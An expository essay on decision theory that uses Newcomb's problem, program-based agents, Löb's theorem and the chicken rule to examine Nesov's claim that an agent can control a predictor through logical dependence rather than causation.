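# Control through dependence: when an agent can control a stronger predictor

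## Newcomb's problem and agents described as programs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and desires. The agent's reward depends on a forecast someone else has made of its choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate among philosophers without a consensus on the answer. In a 2011 forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov claimed that an agent can control even a party that has already predicted it. Newcomb's problem is the simplest case on which to test that claim.

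### Two boxes and a forecast

The agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor (a party that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do or would do) put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to one-box. The predictor has left, and nothing can now change the contents. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor's past forecasts were right 99% of the time.

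| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One natural way to compare the two choices is to average the payoffs in each row, weighting each by how likely it is given that the agent makes that choice:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

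The gap is so large that the predictor could be much worse and one-boxing would still come out ahead. For a predictor with accuracy R, Neal gives the value of one-boxing as R × $1,000,000 and the value of two-boxing as $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The first exceeds the second whenever R is above 0.5005, so on this calculation a predictor barely better than a coin is enough. (Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal thinks he was wrong about that, and that many people would still take one.)

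The argument for two-boxing does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The contents are already settled, so the agent is in one of these two cases, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) adds an onlooker who can see into both boxes and who wants the agent to take both, whatever she sees.

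In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle behind this argument, then defend two-boxing on other grounds.

The first calculation requires the 99% figure to hold for this agent, given everything she knows, and a good overall record doesn't guarantee that. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. It would then be silly of her to think that one-boxing comes with a 99% chance of a million dollars. She is in effect facing a different problem, in which both boxes are transparent.

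### Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by their expected utility conditional on the agent's taking them, where expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values. The calculation that gave $990,000 and $11,000 is EDT's calculation, and EDT one-boxes. The standard complaint against it is that it treats an action as good when the action is merely good news. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer; there a simple EDT agent gives up smoking, which does nothing whatever about the lesion. (Some refinements of EDT do smoke in that case, and they also two-box.)

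Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they cause. A CDT agent imagines setting its own action, recalculates whatever is causally downstream, and holds everything else fixed, including the contents of the opaque box. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So CDT two-boxes however accurate the predictor is. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call CDT the modern academic standard but object that it is unstable, because a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would become a one-boxer before the prediction but not after it.

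Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code and a string of memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output. In the formal version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input. It then applies the best mapping to the input it receives.

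In the standard Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so there are only two policies to compare and being updateless makes little difference. The way UDT works out the consequences of a policy matters more. It supposes that the agent's program has a certain output and works out what else follows. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and anyone who sees one display can infer the other, although neither calculator affects the other. Similarly, something depends logically on the agent's program if facts about it follow from an assumption about the program's output, whether or not a cause links the two. If the predictor's forecast depends logically on the agent's program, then assuming that the program one-boxes implies that the opaque box is full, so UDT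 one-boxes.

### The problem as a program

Logical dependence is easier to examine when the agent and its surroundings are both computer programs. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent. The program `agent()` returns a number that stands for an action. The program `world()` calls `agent()` and returns the resulting payoff. Neither takes any input, and `agent()` has access to the source code of both. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem takes three lines:

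```
def world():
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    box1 = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return box1 + box2
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction, which determines what goes into the opaque box. The second call is the choice, which determines whether the agent also collects the $1,000. A deterministic program without inputs returns the same number every time, so prediction and choice always match. The predictor here is perfect, and the table's payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0 never occur. (A predictor that is right 99% of the time would need some source of randomness.)

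This is a simplification, and some people would say it changes the problem. Neal restricts the standard problem to human participants. He also argues that near-perfect prediction of a human would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts, and that the person then could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. This would give a causal decision theorist a causal reason to one-box, because she may be the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the box. The two identical calls in `world()` resemble Neal's simulation case much more than they resemble a predictor who relies on age and education.

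How should someone write `agent()` so that `world()` returns as much as possible? Running `world()` to see what it returns is no use: `world()` calls `agent()`, which would run `world()`, which would call `agent()`, and the computation would never finish. A second idea is to replace every call to `agent()` with the constant 1, compute the result, do the same with 2, and pick the better number. For the program above this works perfectly well, and Slepnev concedes in the discussion under his post that anything cleverer adds little in cases so simple. But suppose the predictor uses a program of its own, `agent2()`, with completely different code that happens to compute the same answer:

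```
def world2():
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    box1 = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return box1 + box2
```

Now the substitution replaces only the second call. Whatever `agent2()` returns, replacing `agent()` with 2 gives a total $1,000 higher than replacing it with 1. This repeats the dominance argument, so the agent two-boxes and collects $1,000. The agent is comparing the real situation with an impossible one, in which two programs that always agree have different outputs.

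The agent can deal with this if it can prove that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same number. From the assumption `agent() == 1`, it can then derive `agent2() == 1`, and from that a payoff of $1,000,000. Nobody has to mark the places in the world's code where the agent's decision matters, because the agent finds them as part of finding the proof.

Slepnev's agent goes through all proofs up to some maximum length and notes every theorem of the form "`agent() == A` implies `world() == U`". It picks the theorem with the largest U and returns the corresponding A. The search always ends because there are finitely many proofs up to that length and the agent never calls itself. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant theorems are that `agent() == 1` implies `world() == 1000000` and that `agent() == 2` implies `world() == 1000`, so the agent returns 1.

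The agent has only one output, so one of the two assumptions it reasons from is false. In formal logic, an implication with a false first part is true. Since the agent returns 1, the sentence "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == 1000000000`" is therefore true. If the agent proved that sentence, it would two-box, expecting a billion dollars. Whether it can prove the sentence depends on the formal system in which it searches for proofs.

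### Proof systems and soundness

A proof system consists of a formal language, some axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, all precise enough that a computer can check whether a given list of sentences is a proof. The system is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that the system never proves both a statement and its negation, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

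Agents of this kind usually reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the natural numbers, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. An agent can use a theory of numbers to reason about programs because source code and the steps of a computation can be encoded as numbers. The claim "`agent()` returns 1" then becomes an extremely long statement of arithmetic.

Suppose PA is sound and the agent's search finds a proof of "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == 1000000000`". No other theorem has as high a payoff, so the agent returns 2. But then `agent() == 2` is true and `world()` returns 1000, so the theorem is false. A sound system has no false theorems, so the search cannot have found that proof. The same reasoning applies to any theorem with an inflated payoff. When the agent acts on a theorem, it makes the first part true, and soundness then guarantees the payoff. The implication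 for the rejected action is harmless because the agent can't make use of the fact that its assumption is false.

The agent therefore cannot discover its own decision during the search. A proof that `agent()` does not return 2, if it were slightly shorter than the length limit, could be extended to a proof that returning 2 yields a billion dollars, and the agent would then return 2. PA does prove that the agent returns 1, because the output of any program that halts can be verified by writing out its whole computation. But that computation includes the entire search, so a proof of this kind is too long for the search to find.

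An agent can reach true conclusions and still choose badly. A commenter under Slepnev's post considers a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that relies on a source of probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose this source assigns 99% to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have paid. Yet both sentences are true, the first because the agent never takes action 1. Slepnev's proof search avoids this problem if its length limit is high enough, because it will also find the theorem that action 1 pays 1000, and it acts on the largest payoff it finds.

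Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the search with no length limit. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks for each policy whether PA proves that the policy leads to that outcome, and returns the first policy for which such a proof exists. Nobody could run this, since it requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists; they intend it as a definition of the best choice. The method is reliable for an agent's reasoning about its own output, but much less reliable for reasoning about what other programs could have done. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and the procedure is used to find which of "High", "Med" and "Low" would be best for it. PA easily proves that the program never outputs "Med", and hence that outputting "Med" implies the best outcome on the list, so the procedure may recommend "Med" even though "High" is better. This problem doesn't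 arise when the program is the search procedure itself, provided PA is consistent, because a proof that the procedure never selects some policy would lead it to select that policy.

All of this rests on an assumption about PA that PA cannot itself supply. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, and so it cannot prove its own soundness either. A stronger system can. ZFC, which stands for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the usual foundation for modern mathematics. It proves everything that PA proves, because in ZFC one can construct the natural numbers as a set and derive each of PA's axioms for them. It also proves that PA is sound: one defines what it is for a statement of arithmetic to be true of that set, checks that PA's axioms are true and that its rules lead from truths only to truths, and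 concludes that every theorem of PA is true. (ZFC cannot do the same for itself, for the same Gödelian reason.)

This gives an observer who reasons in ZFC an advantage over an agent that searches for proofs in PA. The observer can start from the soundness of PA, repeat the argument about inflated payoffs, and find a short proof that the agent returns 1, without running the agent's search.

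## What control through dependence means

Nesov stated his claim in a comment on Will Newsome's 29 December 2011 post on the forum LessWrong: "You control things to the extent their dependence on your actions controls your actions."

Nesov was replying to a puzzle Newsome had raised about mathematical objects. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) describes an agent that tries to influence the universal prior, a probability distribution over all finite strings of bits. The definition of this distribution refers to every possible program, including the agent's own, so the agent's behaviour has some effect on how probable each string is. Newsome's post replaced the universal prior with Chaitin's constant, a number whose digits encode whether each possible program ever halts. No ordinary computer can work this out in general, so anyone who had the digits would have a halting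 oracle, an imaginary device that answers every such question. Because the constant covers the agent's own program, the agent seemed to control an oracle far stronger than itself and, through it, even stronger oracles.

### What has to depend on what

Nesov's sentence uses the word "control" twice, so it looks circular as a definition. It isn't circular if "controls your actions" means that the dependence is the agent's reason for acting as it does, and that the agent would have acted differently if the dependence had been different. On that reading, an agent controls the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem if the contents depend on the agent's action and the agent chooses its action because of how the contents depend on it.

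In Neal's story of the philosophy student, the prediction doesn't depend on her choice, because the predictor asks her only whether she studies philosophy. Suppose she doesn't know this and one-boxes because she believes the predictor has foreseen her choice in detail. She is acting on a dependence that doesn't exist. The box would have been empty whatever she did, so she has no control over it.

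Now take an agent whose entire program is `return 1`, and a predictor that reads the program before filling the box. The forecast depends on the program's output, and the agent collects $1,000,000. But nothing about the box plays any part in producing the 1. If the predictor reversed its rule and filled the box only for two-boxers, the program would still return 1 and would get nothing, whereas an agent that controlled the box would switch to taking both. (A piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, an example from Nesov's comment, is much like this program.)

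An agent can also want to use a dependence but be unable to, because it can't predict what its actions would do. Whether a safe opens depends on the code someone types. A thief who doesn't know the code can type any of a million numbers, including the right one, but she can't choose a number because it opens the safe. Nesov writes that an agent can control something that knows all about it, but only if the agent can predict how its possible actions affect that thing. He thought the agent was unlikely to be able to predict this unless the stronger party allows it.

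Nesov doesn't explain what "to the extent" measures. It could measure the strength of the dependence, meaning how much the probability of an outcome differs between the agent's possible actions. With a predictor of accuracy R, the opaque box is full with probability R if the agent one-boxes and 1 − R if it two-boxes, a difference of 2R − 1. For R = 0.99 the difference is 0.98. For R = 0.5005, the break-even accuracy in Newcomb's problem, it is 0.001, and an extra 0.001 chance of $1,000,000 is worth exactly the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up. By this measure, a person gains little from resolving to fight every bully at any cost in the hope that bullies will foresee it and leave him alone. A bully can't read his mind and will expect about the same resistance either way.

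The grammar of the sentence suggests a different measure, which is how far the dependence governs the action. An agent that one-boxes out of habit nine times in ten, and thinks about the predictor only the tenth time, has less control than one that always thinks about it, although their boxes are equally sensitive to what they do. Control can also be partial because the agent may control whether the box is full but not what colour it is. Nesov's comment gives no way to combine these into a single quantity. The question matters less for agents that act on proofs, because they either have a proof about the consequences of an action or don't.

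### Controlling a program that has no inputs

An engineer's control problem usually has variables to set and a formula that gives the outcome for each setting. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, asks how an agent can control something with no variables. A constant program takes no parameters, so its code alone determines its output. Slepnev's `world()` is one, and so is `world2()`, in which the separate program `agent2()` makes the prediction.

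One might think that the call to `agent()` inside `world2()` is a kind of input, a slot for the agent's decision. But one can replace the call with the agent's code, Nesov points out, and then no slot remains. To show how misleading a slot can be, he rewrites the problem so that it has one:

```
def world3(action):
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    box1 = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return box1 + box2
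```

`world3()` takes the output of `agent()` as its parameter, `action`. The problem is the same as before, but the payoff now appears to depend on the decision only through `action`. An agent that assumed this would two-box and get $1,000. Nesov calls this error explicit dependence bias. His remedy is to define a constant program that returns `world3(agent())` and let the agent work out how the result depends on its decision.

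For `world2()` this takes only a few steps once the agent has proved that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same number, because each assumption about its own decision then fixes the prediction as well. The agent ends up with a pair of implications:

- `agent() == 1` ⇒ `world2() == 1000000`
- `agent() == 2` ⇒ `world2() == 1000`

It then returns 1. Nesov calls such a pair a moral argument for the action, because proving the pair gives the agent a justification for acting. Once it has the pair, the agent returns 1 because its program instructs it to return the action with the better proven payoff. This step isn't a further deduction, since the agent has no axiom from which to infer that it returns 1.

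The agent can decide what `world2()` returns even though the code already fixes the output. Its decision doesn't change the output from one value to another, but the agent may not be able to work out the output from what it knows about the program. In particular, it normally can't derive whether `agent() == 1` is true, yet it can make the statement true by returning 1. Since it has already proved what follows from `agent() == 1`, returning 1 also settles that `world2()` returns 1,000,000. The computation of this number includes the agent's deliberation twice, once as `agent()` and once in disguised form as `agent2()`. An agent that deliberated differently and returned 2 would have had different code, and the `world2()` containing it would have returned 1,000.

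Another way to express this, which the LessWrong entry *ambient decision theory* uses, is that an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. "The number that `world2()` returns" is a fixed definition, and the agent's choice settles which number fits it. Nesov chose the name "ambient control" because the agent doesn't act from any one location. It acts wherever something follows from a statement about its decision, and part of its task is to discover where that is. Soares and Fallenstein point to the price: the agent's algorithm stays simple, but each proof has to do the hard work of identifying every copy and variant of the agent in the environment. (Whether any of this deserves the word "control" is a matter of philosophical dispute.)

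One of the two implications has a false premise. The agent returns 1, so `agent() == 2` is false, and the claim that `world2()` then returns 1,000 describes a logical impossibility. The agent can't notice this. If it proved two different payoffs for two-boxing, say 1,000 and 2,000, it could conclude that it doesn't two-box, which an agent of this kind normally can't do before it acts. Each action therefore appears to have its own coherent world. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov takes this as an account of counterfactuals. The agent recovers the unreal alternatives from the code of the real world, so nobody needs to specify what would have happened or how good it would have been.

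### Conditional prediction without unconditional prediction

In a comment under his 2012 post *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov proposed a second formulation, in which an agent gains control over an event when it can predict the event given an assumption about its own action but can't predict it without one. He called this only "a good candidate". The two implications in `world2()` are conditional predictions, because each is a conclusion about what happens if the agent takes a given action. An unconditional prediction would be a proof that `world2()` returns a particular number, with no assumption about the agent.

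It matters that the agent lacks an unconditional prediction, because having one would give it no basis for choosing between the actions. If it proved `world2() == 1000` outright, it could also prove that one-boxing yields 1,000 and that two-boxing yields 1,000, since a proven statement follows from any assumption. The two actions would then appear equally good. Nesov argues that a decision needs several hypothetical outcomes, just as it needs several hypothetical actions.

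The criterion also guarantees that the action makes a difference. Suppose the agent could predict that the box is full if it one-boxes and also if it two-boxes. Since it knows that it will do one or the other, it could predict unconditionally that the box is full. So if the agent can predict the outcome of every action but can't make an unconditional prediction, at least two of its actions have different outcomes.

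Predictability here is relative to the agent. An observer who reasons in ZFC can prove in advance that an agent searching for proofs in PA returns 1, and therefore that `world2()` returns 1,000,000. The agent still controls the result, because it doesn't have that proof when it decides. So under this criterion, an agent can control something that has already predicted it.

Nesov applies the same distinction to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player that can prove that the other's move will match its own, whichever move it makes, has good reason to cooperate. It needs the implications that connect the two moves, but it must not have a proof of its own move. If the players made themselves unpredictable in every respect, they would also lose those implications,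 and both would do worse.

The 2012 criterion, unlike the 2011 sentence, doesn't specify what the agent does with its predictions. An agent might have both implications about the box, lack any unconditional prediction, and then two-box out of habit. The box is then under its control by the 2012 criterion but not by the 2011 sentence, which requires the dependence to settle the action. The criterion seems best read as a condition for having control available, and the sentence as a description of exercising it.

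The requirement of unpredictability looks too strict for people. Someone who is certain that she will keep tomorrow's appointment doesn't seem to lose control over whether she keeps it. But Nesov has in mind an agent that reasons by formal proof. If such an agent has proved that it won't take some action, it can derive anything from the assumption that it does, so its estimates of that action's consequences become worthless.

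### Self-fulfilling proofs

Soundness keeps a proof-searching agent from acting on theorems that overstate an action's payoff, such as a theorem that two-boxing yields a billion dollars, but it doesn't rule out theorems that understate the payoff of an action the agent then rejects.

Nesov shows this for Newcomb's problem. Here A is the agent's action (1 for one-boxing, 2 for two-boxing) and U is the payoff. For any agent that halts and returns 1 or 2, A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000 are both true. But if the agent two-boxes, A = 1 is false, so A = 1 ⇒ U = 0 is also true. A contrived proof system could list A = 1 ⇒ U = 0 and A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000 at the very beginning. An agent that acts on the first complete set of payoffs it finds will then two-box and get $1,000. Because two-boxing makes both statements true, the agent has relied on nothing false.

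Benja Fallenstein was the first to warn of such spurious proofs, and *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gives a worked case. The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

The agent `A` receives a proof P from a program `Q` and checks it. If P validly proves that some action yields a payoff u and that no other action yields more than u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides in some other way. It is hard to find fault with this rule. (The detour through `Q` is necessary because no proof P can be long enough to contain statements about `A(P)`, which would have to include P itself.)

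Let X be the statement that the payoff is exactly 5 if the agent takes action 1 and at most 5 if it takes any other action. The program `Q` goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of X, and returns it. X can be proved using Löb's theorem, although it looks wrong because the code pays 10 for actions other than 1.

Löb's theorem says that if PA proves a statement of the form "if X is provable in PA, then X", then PA proves X. Anyone who trusts PA believes every statement of this form, but the theorem implies that PA doesn't prove them all. The theorem's hypothesis is about what PA can prove about itself, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes explicit, so our own confidence in PA doesn't satisfy it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which X is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent,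 so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

The argument that the agent takes action 1 goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves X. Then `Q`, which tries every proof, finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. `A` checks this proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
3. So `A(Q()) == 1` is true and `U()` returns 5, as X requires. What X claims about other actions now has a false premise and is true for that reason. Hence X is true.
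4. This reasoning uses only the code of the three programs, so PA can reproduce it. PA therefore proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
6. So `Q` really does find a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

PA has proved nothing false. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss a version in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10, and the spurious statement is that taking the $5 yields 5 while taking the $10 yields 0. They add that proofs of such statements can be short.

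By Nesov's 2011 standard, this agent doesn't control its payoff. The code shows that the payoff depends on the action, but the agent acted on a theorem whose proof doesn't use the payoffs of the other actions. If `U` returned 0 instead of 10 for every other action, action 1 would be the right choice, and the agent might still take it because of the spurious proof. It would then get the best available payoff for a reason unrelated to the alternatives, like the program that always returns 1.

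*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to examples of this type. The phrase "the agent proves P" can mean that a proof of P exists in the agent's theory, or that the agent's own search finds one. An agent that searches only for a proof of one bad statement, and acts only if it finds one, isn't trying to maximise anything. It either takes the $5 or runs forever, so it can never take the $10. The objection is valid for `Q`, which searches only for X, and no sensible designer would supply an agent with proofs this way.

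But a bad search can also happen by accident. Suppose that `U` performs a long, complicated computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that another action is better has to include the steps of that computation and becomes long, while the spurious proof doesn't need them and stays about as short as before. If the designer has made the search begin with actions that are likely to have short proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

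Limited computing power does not by itself protect an agent from self-fulfilling proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. He uses it to show that programs that can write proofs about one another can cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Self-fulfilling proofs can therefore be beneficial, and an agent can't just refuse to act on every statement that its own action helps make true. That rule would also exclude good implications about the action the agent chooses.

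In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), a commenter suggests a test that would let the agent recognise the spurious implications and discard them. The test calls an implication silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its premise or proving its conclusion. Slepnev replies that someone could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the test would then give the wrong answer.

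Another commenter proposes reasoning as if every agent had a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. This works in Newcomb's problem if the same accident changes both the prediction and the choice. If accidents affect them independently, one-boxing will seem to pay nothing to an agent that normally two-boxes, because when it one-boxes by accident, the predictor will nearly always have expected two-boxing. Slepnev considers correlated accidents unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

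### The chicken rule

In Slepnev's own solution, which he credits to Nesov and himself, the agent immediately takes any action that its formal system proves it won't take. Slepnev describes this rule, known as the chicken rule, as playing chicken with the universe. Nesov recalls working it out in April 2011 in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

The rule is easiest to analyse for an agent with a halting oracle. The agent uses the oracle to find out whether a statement has a proof in some formal system S, such as PA. It can do this by describing a program that goes through all proofs in S and halts if it finds a proof of the statement, and asking the oracle whether that program halts. The agent `A` then follows three steps:

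1. If S proves `A() ≠ a` for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves `A() = a ⇒ U() = u`. If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves from the code of `U` alone that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,000. If S is sound, it can't prove any other payoff for either action. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing yields 42. One-boxing can't yield both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. Under the chicken rule the agent would then one-box, and S would have proved a falsehood. The same argument applies to two-boxing, so each action has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent one-boxes.

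The same argument works in the world that pays 5 or 10, where the agent has two actions and action 2 pays 10. S proves from the code that action 2 yields 10. If S also proved that action 2 yields at most 5, it would prove that the agent doesn't take action 2, and the agent would then take action 2 and get 10. The Löbian argument fails at this step because it needs an agent that responds to a proof of X by making X true, and an agent with the chicken rule makes X false. As long as S is sound, the agent never uses the rule. The rule matters only because having it in the code prevents certain proofs from existing.

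The oracle helps in another way too. PA can prove what an ordinary halting program returns by writing out its computation. The computation of Slepnev's new agent includes the oracle's answers, among them the answer that S doesn't prove `A() ≠ 1`. S can't confirm this. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if S could show that there is even one statement it doesn't prove, it would have shown its own consistency, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out. The universe remains deterministic, but S can't derive what the agent does. S can still derive what follows from each action, which is the combination that Nesov's 2012 criterion requires. (*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) restates this type of agent as a formula in modal logic, again with a world that pays 10 or 5.)

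Slepnev likes the model mainly because it gives "optimal" a clear meaning: the agent returns whatever action S proves to be best, if there is one. The agent gives up when some action has no provable payoff, which Slepnev says often happens in games where the players' positions aren't symmetric. When a commenter proposed counting such actions as worth zero, Slepnev agreed that the variant would work but didn't want to call the resulting agent optimal.

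### Agents without an oracle

No real agent has a halting oracle. A program that applied the chicken rule by searching through all proofs would never finish, because it would never find the proof it was looking for if its proof system is sound. Limiting the length of proofs ends the search, but Slepnev dislikes such a limit because it is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the code of the universe alone.

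Nesov gives a way to choose the limit when one knows how long the useful proofs are. He observes that the agent has to avoid predicting its action only until it has acted. In Newcomb's problem, the implications A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000 have proofs that use nothing about the agent's code. If the system goes through proofs in order of length, the agent will find both within some number of steps N, which depends on their length, and will decide by then at the latest. Nesov therefore has the agent first run the proof system for N steps and act contrary to any prediction of its own action that turns up. An ordinary computer can carry out this "finite diagonal step", as he calls it. If the system is sound, no such prediction turns up, because acting contrary to it would make it false.

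To rule out spurious payoffs as well, the agent has to run the diagonal step for a larger number of steps, M. Suppose the system could prove A = 1 ⇒ U = 0 within N steps. It also proves A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000 within N steps. Together the two proofs yield a proof of A ≠ 1 that is only a little longer than 2L. If M is large enough to cover all proofs of that length, the agent will come across this one during the diagonal step and will one-box, which makes A ≠ 1 false. A sound system can't prove a falsehood, so the spurious payoff doesn't appear within N steps, and the agent one-boxes for the right reason. (Nesov also suggests aiming a diagonal step at a predictor's decision, for agents able to simulate their predictors.)

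This works only if L stays the same when the limit is raised. The commenter endoself points out that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it can lengthen the proofs about the agent, and for some designs no limit may be high enough. Nesov concedes that this is possible. He replies that L doesn't depend on the limit in his example, but that in general one needs an upper bound on L that still holds once M is in the code.

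The difficulty could well arise in `world2()`. When both the prediction and the choice are calls to `agent()`, a proof can treat the agent's output as an unknown number, without analyzing how the program works. In `world2()` the agent must also prove that `agent2()` returns the same number as `agent()`, and that proof may depend on how `agent()` works, including its diagonal step. If the proof has to trace all M steps, it will probably be too long for an M-step search to find, whatever M is. If there is a shortcut, such as a short proof that `agent2()` is `agent()` in different notation, the agent can find it and one-box. A bounded agent's control over a predictor therefore depends partly on how the predictor's program is written.

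## Whether dependence without causation is control

Under Nesov's definition, an agent can control something it has no causal effect on. Many philosophers would refuse to call this control. As Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Can you control the past?*, 31% of the philosophers in a 2009 survey favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer, half of them saying they didn't know the issue well enough. Carlsmith sides with the one-boxers and thinks "control" is the right word for what they have.

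### The software twins

Carlsmith's main example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, puts the two far apart, and gives them exactly the same inputs. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other (cooperate) or take $1,000 for itself (defect). No signal can pass between them before both have chosen.

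| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the predictor. The dominance argument still applies, so a CDT agent defects. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its copy will defect. It then values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But an agent that cooperates will get $1,000,000, because its copy will cooperate too. Carlsmith objects that the CDT agent should not expect to get either of the sums it is comparing.

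His argument that the agent controls its copy goes roughly like this:

1. The two systems run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, so the copy cooperates if and only if the agent does.
2. The agent can know this before it chooses.
3. It is up to the agent whether it cooperates, in whatever sense ordinary choices are up to people in a deterministic world.
4. Since the copy cooperates if and only if the agent does, it is also up to the agent whether the copy cooperates.
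5. An agent that picks its own action in order to settle the copy's action controls the copy's action.

The whiteboards make the link vivid. If the agent wants a sentence to appear on its copy's board, it only has to write the sentence on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail. (Several readers suggested tossing a coin. A coin inside the simulation belongs to the identical inputs and lands the same way in both rooms. A truly random coin could make the boards differ, but then the inputs would no longer be identical.)

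Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to the past. Suppose the copying happens on Monday and the choice on Friday. Anyone with a record of the agent's Monday state could run the program forward and compute Friday's choice, so by cooperating on Friday, the agent settles what its Monday state was going to lead to. The agent doesn't change this fact, because it was never true that the state would lead to defection. Carlsmith distinguishes changing something from controlling it, and adds that in a deterministic world nobody changes the future in that sense either.

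Determinists can object that nothing is up to the agent. Causalists usually accept that the agent's own action is up to the agent, but deny that the copy's action is.

### Whether the agent only learns what is in the box

The prediction is fixed by the time the agent chooses. A causalist concludes that one-boxing gives the agent good news about the box without affecting what is in it. Carlsmith uses Gary Drescher's example of a friend who, like Slate's onlooker, can see into the opaque box, and who recommends taking both boxes whatever she sees. He finds her advice most persuasive when the predictor is a long-dead great-grandfather who left the boxes in the attic and was right only 80% of the time.

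Soares answered the dominance argument in notes to Carlsmith about the essay. He agrees that nobody should take a dominated option, and says the dispute is about which outcomes belong in the table. In the twins' case, the two outcomes in which the agent and its copy act differently are impossible, which leaves $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting. A friend who could see the copy's room would also advise defecting, whatever she saw there, and twins who both took such advice would get $1,000 each.

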